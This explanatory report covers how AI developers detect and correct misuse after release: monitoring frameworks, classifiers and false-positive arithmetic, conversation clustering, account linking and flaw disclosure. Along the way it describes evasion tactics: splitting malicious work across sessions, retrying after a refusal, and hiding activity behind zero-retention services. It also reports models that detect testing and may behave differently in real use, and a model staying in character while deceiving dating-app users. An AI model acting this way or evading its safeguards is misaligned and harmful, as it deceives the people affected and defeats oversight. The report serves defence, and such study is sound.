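# Correcting the misuse of AI models after release: monitoring, complaints, fixes and their limits

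## What it means to correct misuse after release

Some harmful uses of AI models become apparent only after release. Correcting misuse after release means finding such uses, making changes to stop or reduce them, and checking that the changes worked. The developer, the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it, does much of this work. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that build a model into their own products, also do some of it. Regulators, users, outside researchers and copyright holders can each prompt a correction, and regulators can sometimes compel one.

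How much misuse anyone can correct depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls, so the provider can log how people use it and withdraw their access. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. Corrections range from banning one account to withdrawing the whole model. Many corrections change a safeguard, any measure that stops or hinders misuse, such as a filter, a trained refusal or a rule about who gets access.

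### Misuse, faults and uninstructed actions

A person misuses a model when they use it to cause harm, break the law or infringe someone's rights. A man who has an image model produce a sexual picture of a real woman without her consent is misusing it, even if the model is working perfectly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a narrower definition in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), a set of draft voluntary guidelines, mainly for developers. It defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, and it covers serious threats to public safety and security, including weapons development, cyber-attacks and sexual images of children. It does not cover ordinary copyright infringement.

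Unanticipated misuse is misuse whose kind, scale or method the developer had not planned for at release. Even a familiar kind of misuse can be unanticipated in its scale or method. For example, a developer that expected individuals to write propaganda with its model may find a network of automated agents running an entire campaign. How much misuse is unanticipated also depends on how hard the developer looked for it beforehand, and some probably comes as a surprise only because nobody listed the possibilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk managers must consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuses as well as intended uses, but finds the methods for doing so immature. It also reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

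A model can malfunction even when its user means no harm. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recount in *Deployment corrections* (2023) that Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it hallucinated, meaning it presented false statements as fact. NIST also counts sycophancy, where a model flatters a user to the point of encouraging delusions or self-harm, as a malfunction.

Agents, which are models with tools that let them pursue a goal on their own, can go wrong in another way. An agent with access to a firm's accounts might make a payment that nobody asked for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, calls this a control incident: an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. (US agencies have begun to write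 "super intelligence", or SI, for AI; Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes the presidential campaign behind the change.) An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it (prompt injection), the agencies count the agent's resulting actions as instructed. This is misuse, because a person has turned the model to harmful ends.

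An odd payment in an agent's log could at first be any of these things, and the remedies differ. Banning an account may stop a fraudster, but it won't stop a model from inventing facts.

### Why tests before release miss some misuse

Developers now commonly test a model before they release it, but they do so in controlled settings, and real users enter inputs that the testers didn't think of. A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so a request that it refuses in testing may succeed on a later attempt. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) describes both problems and adds that businesses use models in new contexts and connect them to other software, which increases the number of situations a test would have to cover. It also notes that some models have detected when they were being tested, which raises the suspicion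 that they behave differently in real use.

Testing for misuse is harder still, because testers have to imitate attackers. They may lack a real attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge, as NIST points out in AI 800-1, and a realistic test can itself be dangerous or unethical. Safeguards are also brittle, and a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply once someone rewords it. Tests can also overstate the risk, as when a cheap early benchmark suggests a dangerous ability that a more realistic trial does not confirm.

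Even a very good test measures a model only as it was on the day of the test, with the tools and techniques available then. O'Brien and colleagues list ways a model can become more capable after release. Researchers can connect it to outside tools, write software that lets it plan and act in steps, or automate the search for better prompts. The developer may also release small updates without a new risk assessment.

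They illustrate the point with an invented case. After a long period of safe use, "Company A" raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour. Agent programs that used to stall a few minutes into every hour become practical, and start-ups sell them widely. Journalists then discover that opposition forces have used such agents in a campaign to destabilise the government of a small nation. The model has not changed. The danger comes from a commercial decision combined with other people's software, and a test of the model alone would probably not have caught it.

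NIST (2026) has since also put forward a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The agency presents it as support for securing AI systems by continuously monitoring and updating them.

What continuous monitoring involves in practice is less settled. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This produced six kinds of monitoring, which ask:

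- whether a system still works as intended;
- whether its infrastructure gives steady service;
- how people interact with it, and whether it is transparent to them;
- whether it is secure against attacks and misuse;
- whether it complies with the rules;
- what its large-scale effects on people are.

Misuse belongs under security, which took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop discussion.

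Across all six, participants said the field lacked trusted standards. They were often unsure what to measure, and each public database of AI incidents applies its own criteria. Human reviewers struggle to keep up when a product spreads quickly, competitive pressure discourages oversight, and monitoring can intrude on users' privacy. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", which is when correction should begin. These remarks are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they include no figure for how much misuse testing misses, and they were already most of a year old when NIST published them.

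### The correction cycle

Correction begins with a signal of possible misuse. A classifier (a program that labels a prompt, an output or an account as likely misuse or not) flags an account, a victim complains, or a newspaper runs a story. Staff then work out whether the misuse is real or a false positive (a legitimate use wrongly flagged), how serious it is, and what made it possible. They make the correction, check whether the misuse has stopped or only moved elsewhere, and report what happened. The check may well turn up a new signal, which starts the process again.

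In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses "incident reporting" only for formal notice to a government authority. It uses "information sharing" for the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers, governments and civil society.

The sequence is close to the four-stage one that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. They modelled theirs on NIST's 2012 guide to handling computer security incidents, which Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues have since revised in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*.

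1. **Preparation** happens before anything goes wrong. The developer works out the likely threats, sets thresholds that will trigger action, settles who may order a restriction, and arranges fallbacks for customers who depend on the model.
2. **Monitoring and analysis** covers the signal and the assessment. The developer gathers data on the model's abilities and use from many sources, looks for anomalies and passes worrying cases to people with the authority to decide.
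3. **Execution** is the correction itself, which may be anything from blocking one user to shutting the model down. The developer also alerts authorities and customers at this stage.
4. **Recovery and follow-up** means repairing the model, restoring service, reviewing what went wrong and feeding the lessons back into preparation.

In the Company A story, the security team picks up the journalists' findings and takes them to the company's head of information security. After an analysis, the company brings back a limit on prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It tells customers, government agencies and industry partners when it imposes the limit, so reporting need not wait until the end. The company lifts the limit only after it has identified the culprits and tightened the tracking, which takes several months.

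O'Brien and colleagues designed their framework for catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths, and their worked examples are fictional. Everyday fraud or a fake intimate image does not usually warrant an emergency meeting of executives, but the same order of steps applies to these smaller cases. The framework also assumes that the developer controls access to the model, so it excludes openly released models.

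Objective 6 of AI 800-1, "Monitor and respond to misuse", covers much of the same material in five practices. NIST advises developers to monitor their distribution channels for evidence of misuse, for instance by running cheap automated scans and having people review whatever is flagged. It also advises them to prepare a process for responding to incidents, rehearse it where the risk justifies doing so, and give people ways to report misuse. The other two practices are offering outside researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a model in good faith, and offering bounties to those who find weaknesses. A separate objective covers disclosing incidents to others.

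Checking whether a fix worked gets the least attention. NIST recommends that developers periodically assess whether their detection systems work, but Objective 6 contains no practice for finding out whether a response ended the misuse. In its comments on the first draft, IAPS had asked NIST for something closer to a full cycle, with the objectives arranged along the life of a model, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional cases, a company tests its repaired model before restoring service and may bring in outsiders to certify the result. The guidance on agent incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA explicitly includes verifying containment before letting an agent resume, but it covers training and evaluation, not misuse by customers.

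NIST seems never to have finalised AI 800-1, its guidelines on managing misuse risk. It released the second draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) web page invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* recorded no step after that comment period closed. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST staff announced plans for new recommendations on responding to misuse and malfunction. NIST's November bulletin on the event, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. For now, NIST's advice to developers on responding to misuse remains a voluntary draft.

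### Who can see misuse and who can act on it

The organisation that can see misuse is often not the one that can change the system. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, traced who holds usage data under different arrangements. OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it holds all the usage data. Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4, so that product's data passes through both companies. Mistral, a French developer, has offered its Mistral Large model through Microsoft's cloud service, which places Microsoft between the developer and the user.

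| How people reach the model | Who can see the use | Who can change the system |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer, including accounts, prompts and outputs | The developer: the model, its safeguards, the app and users' access |
| The developer's programming interface (API) | The deployer sees its own users. The developer receives the prompts and outputs but may not know who the users are | The developer can change the model and its safeguards, or cut the deployer off. The deployer can change its product and ban its users |
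| A cloud reseller | The cloud company processes the traffic, subject to confidentiality. The deployer sees its own users. The developer depends on what the others share | The cloud company can restrict access or add filters. The developer can supply a new version. The deployer can change its product |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy, and a cloud company if the copy runs on rented servers | Whoever runs the copy. The developer can publish a new version but cannot recall the old one |

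When a deployer's product uses a developer's programming interface, the developer may clearly see misuse but be unable to identify the person responsible. Cutting off the deployer's account would also cut off every legitimate user of the product. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that reaching a deployer's users may require identity checks and data-sharing agreements.

When a model is sold through a reseller, the developer may not see its misuse. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of developers' transparency, which found that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from a customer, and passes the information on. Even a willing company may be unable to share its activity logs. They may contain personal data that it cannot lawfully share without consent, and its privacy commitments to business customers may prevent it from sharing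 the rest. Stein and colleagues point out that cloud companies can still process usage data anonymously for safety purposes. When people run downloaded weights on their own machines, no cloud company is involved, and the usage data is scattered among many small operators.

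## How developers find misuse in their own usage data

The developer of a hosted model can search its own records for misuse. Programs scan the traffic and flag a small part of it, further checks dismiss most of the flags, and people investigate the rest. An investigation often starts with one conversation, widens to everything done on that account, and then extends to other accounts the same people control. Most public detail about this work comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude, and some comes from Google, which develops Gemini.

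### Classifiers on prompts and outputs

Developers usually start looking for misuse with classifiers that score prompts, outputs or both. Some run while the user is waiting and block the exchange if the score is too high. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes real-time safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that block requests for prohibited work such as developing ransomware. Other classifiers only label an exchange so that someone can review it later. Google uses classifiers and protections inside the model to limit misuse of Gemini, and it disables malicious accounts.

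A blocked request can start an investigation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one of the company's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application in May 2026, along with every exchange connected with it. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus in work on how easily it spreads and how well it evades immunity. Staff investigated despite the block, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

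Classifiers work best on requests that look harmful on their own, but a lot of misuse involves requests that look ordinary. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run thousands of invented people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Its system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model) resembled one for an ordinary role-play or companion app. No single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving its customers and charging them for messages. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

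Requests for routine paperwork can be just as hard to classify. Someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to seek goods for Russian defence customers. They asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, as honest buyers do every day.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hold 100 million conversations with a model each day and 1,000 of them are misuse. A classifier that catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate conversations would flag 950 cases of misuse and about 500,000 legitimate conversations each day.

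The classifier flags 950 cases of misuse. It also flags 499,995 legitimate conversations, because 0.5% of a huge number is still a large number. Only about 0.2% of the flags are correct. In general:

share of flags that are correct = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the share of conversations that are misuse, *c* is the share of misuse that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate conversations that it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, catching more misuse barely changes the share of flags that are correct. For half the flags to be correct, this classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 105,000 legitimate conversations, but it currently flags 1 in 200.

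A developer can instead add a second stage, such as a larger, slower model that rereads each flagged conversation. If that model keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 15% of the remaining flags are correct.

| | Misuse | Legitimate use | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | |
| Flags from the classifier | 950 | 499,995 | 0.2% |
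| Flags after the second stage | 855 | 5,000 | 15% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each conversation, the developer would need about 5,200 people working eight-hour days to read everything the classifier flags, but only about 60 to read what remains after the second stage. Those reviewers will still find nothing wrong in roughly six conversations out of seven, and the tedium makes it easier to miss a real case. Another 145 cases of misuse a day never reach them.

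The same numbers look worse to users, because a stranger sees 5,000 legitimate conversations each day. If the developer banned people automatically at this point, it would act on nearly six legitimate conversations for every case of misuse. If the errors fell at random, someone who has ten conversations a day would have about a one-in-six chance of having at least one wrongly flagged within a year.

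False alarms are probably concentrated among certain users. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a security tester who asks about break-ins will trigger the classifier repeatedly, while most people never will. The assumed 1% false-positive rate for the second stage is also optimistic, because the only legitimate conversations that reach that model are ones the classifier has already flagged.

A developer can make a classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more misuse. The right sensitivity depends on how much harm the misuse could do. Anthropic restricts a wide range of biology questions on its recent models, although many of them have good uses, because it can no longer rule out that those models would help someone do dangerous research. It would make little sense to be as strict about spam.

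### Grouping conversations to find new patterns

A classifier detects the kinds of misuse it was built to detect. To find other kinds, a developer can group similar conversations and examine the groups. Suppose several hundred accounts each ask for 50 short posts praising the same minister, in the voices of ordinary citizens. One such request might come from a campaign volunteer, but several hundred that share a template look like an organised operation. Grouping can reveal that pattern even if nobody had thought to look for it.

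Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this sorting, and introduced it in *Clio* (2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of the system's privacy, sets out the main stages:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Clio groups similar descriptions into clusters. It removes clusters that contain few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
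3. Clio produces a summary of each remaining cluster.
4. Another model grades the summary for privacy from 1, for text with names or locations in it, to 5, for text with only general details.

A further stage arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, mainly to make them easier to browse.

When Anthropic tested Clio on synthetic conversations with known topics, the system recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, as *Clio* reports. This measures how well it sorts conversations by topic and is only weak evidence of how well it finds misuse. A cluster accurately labelled "writing social media posts" can still contain a propaganda campaign, which an analyst would have to notice.

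Removing the small clusters protects individuals, but it also hides some offenders. A person working alone on a weapon may have only a few conversations that resemble nobody else's, and Clio drops such conversations. Grouping is therefore suited to finding large-scale misuse, such as spam or coordinated propaganda.

*Clio* acknowledges two remaining privacy risks. Personal details might survive every stage, especially if the stages fail in the same way. A summary might also reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic audits the system regularly, and its evaluations suggested that such failures were unlikely. *CLIOPATRA* has since shown that an attacker can extract private information from summaries of this kind, so the four layers of protection do not guarantee privacy. Acting on a suspicious cluster is more intrusive, because staff have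 to trace the anonymous summary back to the people behind it.

All of this depends on the developer having kept the conversations. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and outputs once it has answered. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but the platform that served the virologists also used a zero-retention service, to hide what its users were asking. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators have no stored conversations to read afterwards.

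In that case they learned a good deal from the platform's developers, who had built it using Claude accounts outside the zero-retention service. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator returned within days. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention. Anthropic now argues that it cannot safely offer advanced biology capabilities without retaining some data.

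Short retention periods limit how much past misuse a company can investigate. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, an investigator who discovers a six-month campaign can read only the last month of it. Longer retention would help the investigator, but it would also keep more of other users' conversations in storage, where a thief could steal them or a court could order the company to hand them over.

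### From one conversation to the whole account

A second flag on the same account is much stronger evidence of misuse than the first. In the invented example, an honest user with 20 conversations has about a 1-in-1,000 chance that one wrongful flag survives both stages. The chance of two would be about 1 in 2 million if errors were independent, but the security tester's case shows that they aren't, so someone still has to read the account's history before deciding.

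Reading all of a user's sessions together also gives a reviewer a much better chance of seeing the purpose of a task that the user has split up. An Iranian developer of malicious software broke projects into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the work was split across later, smaller sessions. A group in northern Yemen spread the software for a guided rocket over many sessions, so that no single session showed its whole purpose.

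Users also reveal their identity or purpose over time. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a connection comes from, but their operators told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. A person in Bangladesh who produced invented political stories in bulk had named the program "fake_news_3.py".

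Investigators with a long list of suspicious accounts have to decide which to examine first. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's Threat Intelligence team had found the accounts. The researchers summarized what each account had done, matched the summary against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and then gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

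The score adds together the threat the user seems to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas traditionally multiply their parts, so a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because someone who has built working malware deserves attention even if no victim is known. The drawback of adding is that the score cannot predict whether an attack would succeed.

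The number of methods an account used was only weakly related to its risk score (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match), and technical skill was not a much better predictor. One espionage group, which Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, scored the full 100 while using about as many methods as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It was more dangerous because it had set up an AI agent to carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. A system that only counted suspicious requests would have ranked this group in the middle, and Anthropic is now developing signals for that kind of autonomous work.

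The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues suggest that attackers may be getting more out of AI, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The risk score also draws on Anthropic's own classifiers, which may have changed. The team included only the 832 accounts for which it had enough detail, so the data cannot be used to estimate how common such misuse is on Claude.

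### Linked accounts and stolen ones

Determined offenders rarely rely on one account. The Bangladeshi operation rotated through 29. Investigators connect accounts by what they share, such as servers, templates or a route into the service. Anthropic used one shared identifier on a hosting service to tie about 70 apparently independent news sites to a single Claude account, which it traced to a French advertising agency.

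These links can be misleading, because unrelated people may use the same VPN or reseller. In one biology case, the apparent user was a relay that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Even a correctly linked account may contain no misuse. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian group that was writing software for attack drones, and the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Since Anthropic bans every account it can link to a weapons developer, a mistaken link could lead it to ban an honest user.

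Someone without an account can misuse a model by stealing an API key, a secret code that connects a business's software to the model and identifies the customer to bill. The thief then uses the model at the owner's expense, and the provider's logs show the owner's name. A French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, ran a campaign against European political parties for a month entirely on stolen keys. The campaign's traffic was mixed in with that of the keys' real owners. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

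The owner of a hijacked account may be the first to notice the misuse, when the bill arrives. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud charges, and eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) puts it at more than $100,000 a day. A sudden jump in spending is therefore a useful signal, though a careful thief can stay below the level that would attract attention. Developers also need to find out who is behind the traffic before acting, because the account holder in these cases is a victim of the misuse.

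A developer can link only the activity on its own models, so it sees only part of an operation that also uses other companies' models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a different company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. The virologists' platform sent a more permissive competing model the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers in both cases. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier misconduct, and Anthropic then found a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

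### When reviewers cannot tell what the work is for

Human reviewers can establish who did something more easily than why. Anthropic describes five biology cases from 2026 in which the same knowledge might serve medicine or a weapon. The chikungunya project could have led to a better vaccine. A researcher who spent several weeks planning experiments on bird flu could have helped scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early. Another project was meant to weaken a virus in the family that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers let it through, but knowing which genes weaken a virus also shows which ones to preserve.

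In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims such as new painkillers. The classifier hardly interfered, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and this was expert work on new compounds. The work raised suspicion because both researchers belonged to state-supported programmes and one asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. But scientists are sometimes vague for commercial reasons, or because they fear a rival will publish first.

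Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it is not available. Anthropic could establish this without knowing what the research was for. The scientists themselves may not have known. Anthropic points to the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, where thousands of researchers worked on biological weapons and most believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

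Reading more conversations might not resolve this. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot allow beneficial work and stop harmful work when both involve the same requests, and that only vetted users should have access to its models' most advanced biology abilities. Vetting shifts attention from what people ask to who they are. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of "adversarial" states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A policy that relies on affiliation will cast suspicion on many of the scientists doing such work.

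### What Anthropic and Google found

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The table shows how some of these operations were discovered and what Anthropic says about how long they lasted.

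| Operation | How Anthropic noticed it | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner | Not stated, though it produced content daily |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Not stated |
| About 70 fake news sites | Its own continuing investigations in the region | The sites date from mid-2025, and the ban came no earlier than December |
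| Chikungunya research platform | A classifier blocked a request | Not stated. The operator returned within days of the ban in May 2026 |
| Bird flu research | Not stated | Several weeks and thousands of messages |
| Russian drone software | An internal investigation | From mid-May 2026, with no end date given |
| Fake people on dating apps | Not stated | At least two weeks in April 2026 |
| Alibaba's alleged distillation of Claude | Not stated for this case | At least May to July 2026 |

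Outside tips revealed two of the nine influence operations in the report. Anthropic says it found the other seven through its own detection systems or investigations. But "internal investigation" could mean anything from a classifier's flag to an analyst's hunch, so it gives other developers little idea of which method to copy.

The information on duration is also incomplete, but it shows that detection can take a while. Anthropic says it stopped the network of fake news sites early, before the sites had built a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Few people seem to have read them, so the claim is fair if judged by audience. The dating-app case is harder to call early, because the invented people exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people in just two weeks.

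Large campaigns are not always detected quickly either. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba's distillation campaign, which peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The company looks for such networks by checking account data for irregular activity and by running classifiers built to recognise attempts to extract a model's abilities.

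These investigations also exposed people who had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. The forwarded requests included internal code and working passwords from an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company. The engineer had no way of knowing that Anthropic would receive this material or describe the incident publicly.

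Google's evidence comes from a wider range of sources. Its Threat Intelligence Group published the latest edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers misuse of Gemini and of tools that Google does not make, and describes attackers moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. The May edition drew on activity in Gemini, the group's research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that helps organisations respond to break-ins. Mandiant's work can reveal misuse that leaves no trace in Gemini's logs, including misuse of a competitor's model.

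Google has also reported finding, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way to attack a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about) that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this.

### Whether outsiders can check these findings

Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and describes them as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Outsiders cannot inspect the conversations, so they mostly have to trust its account of who was responsible and how much Claude helped. Anthropic also has an interest in some of the findings, because its distillation cases accuse competitors and its biology cases support the restricted access it favours. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but they give readers reason to want a second source.

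Outsiders can check some of the cases. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the operation in the Central African Republic. A surveillance platform that Anthropic linked to the company S2T closely matched a product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023, from a leaked brochure. For several influence operations, Anthropic also lists websites, social media accounts and archived posts that other investigators can examine. It provides nothing similar for the biology cases. It withheld the countries, institutions and precise methods because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm and the details might be dangerous. This is reasonable, but it makes the most alarming cases in the report the hardest to check.

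Developers still have good reason to publish the cases they find. They sometimes see an operation while its organisers are planning it, long before a social media company or a government could. Investigators of weapons programmes, for example, have traditionally had to work from recovered hardware and public records. A published case can help other developers recognise the same pattern in their own logs, and gives governments some idea of what to look for.

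The report also includes failures that Anthropic could have kept quiet about. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request, then complied when the user tried again. In another, it complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. These admissions make the report more credible. However, neither the September report nor the study of 832 accounts gives the number of accounts that investigators examined and cleared, so outsiders cannot work out from them how often Anthropic's flags are wrong.

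## Reports from users, victims and outside researchers

A developer's logs don't cover what happens after an output leaves its system. They may show that someone made a video of an actor greeting a fan, but not that the fan later sent that person money. In March 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke publicly about swindlers who used deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person, to defraud fans in this way. Most of the targets were older women. One nearly divorced her husband and planned to cross the country to meet a man she believed was Jin Dong, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by a Stanford University institute.

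The fans, their families and the actor could all see harm that the company whose tool made the clips could not see. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) call them "affected people" and distinguish them from a model's users, its hosts and the businesses that build on it. Stein and Dunlop also point out that AI often affects people without their knowledge, and people can't report misuse they haven't noticed.

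### Report buttons

Many chatbots have a button beside each answer that lets the user rate or report it. One click is enough to send a report, but the company learns far more if the user also picks a reason or writes a sentence. On a hosted product, staff can usually look up the conversation, so the user doesn't have to prove what the model produced. The report goes to whoever runs the product, so if that is a deployer, the model's developer may never hear of it.

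Companies may use these ratings in bulk rather than read them one by one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company compares total thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it tests a new ChatGPT model on a small group of users, and it has also used the ratings in training. Totals are little help in finding misuse, because a thumbs-down might mean that an answer was dangerous or merely dull. The person misusing the model may also be the only one who sees the buttons, and a scammer who receives a convincing script has no reason to complain.

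Users who want a faster response sometimes go public. In July 2025 people posted screenshots of Grok, xAI's chatbot, praising Hitler and producing antisemitic abuse. The screenshots spread across the social network X within hours, and xAI removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. Stanford HAI notes that xAI had recently relaxed the chatbot's safety filters, so this change was partly to blame. Publicity brought a quick response in this case, but it depends on strangers finding an output shocking enough to share.

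In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, the non-profit Partnership on AI asks model providers to publish how users submit feedback, what feedback arrives and what the provider does with it. Its latest review of 13 providers, *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), found moderate progress on this, but also that providers put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about wider safety concerns. Someone who discovers how to steal data through a chatbot therefore probably has a clearer route to the right team than someone who discovers that the chatbot will help a stalker.

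### Complaints from victims

A victim often has no account with the developer, no copy of the prompt and no idea which model was involved. To investigate, the developer needs something it can match against its records, such as the file, a link to it and the approximate date it appeared. It also needs to know why the material is harmful and may need proof of the victim's identity. Staff then have to work out whether their model made the file. A watermark, a hidden mark that some tools add to their output, can help if nobody has removed it.

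The developer may be able to do little even when a complaint is clearly justified. If the culprit used a hosted model, staff may be able to find the account and look for other victims. But they cannot delete copies of the material from other companies' websites, so the victim has to complain to those companies as well.

Many victims will go first to whoever can stop the immediate damage. When the American fabric retailer Joann filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, criminals put up imitations of its website and took payment for goods that never arrived. Cybersecurity experts said new AI tools let criminals copy a real site in minutes and put up dozens of variations, according to Stanford HAI. Joann warned the public and urged victims to dispute the charges. A dispute may recover one customer's money, but the card company has no particular reason to tell an AI developer about it, so the developer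 could miss the whole campaign.

Complaints about copyright, or about the use of someone's face or voice, can also rest on specific legal rights. There are few public figures on other misuse. Partnership on AI found that providers report sexual images of children that users upload or generate, but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Without an estimate of prevalence, even a complete count of complaints would not show what share of victims had complained.

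### Researchers' flaw reports and bounties

Outside researchers can find a weakness before it harms anyone. Suppose a researcher discovers that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent if the request is written as a chemistry exam in Latin. A useful report would give the exact prompts, the model's version and settings, and the number of attempts that succeeded, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. The developer then tries to reproduce the result, judges how serious it is, prepares a fix and agrees with the researcher when to publish.

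Software companies have done this for decades under the name coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces the American version to the Morris worm of 1988, the first large attack to disrupt the internet severely. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by setting up a coordination centre with Carnegie Mellon University. The centre has since helped coordinate responses to thousands of software flaws.

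AI adds a difficulty, because a trick that defeats one model may also work on a competitor's model, and on every product built with either. Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed a system of coordinated flaw disclosure for AI with three parts:

- a standard report form, with rules of conduct for the researchers who use it;
- disclosure programmes at each developer that accept a broad range of flaws and protect researchers from legal action;
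- shared infrastructure that passes a report to everyone the flaw may affect.

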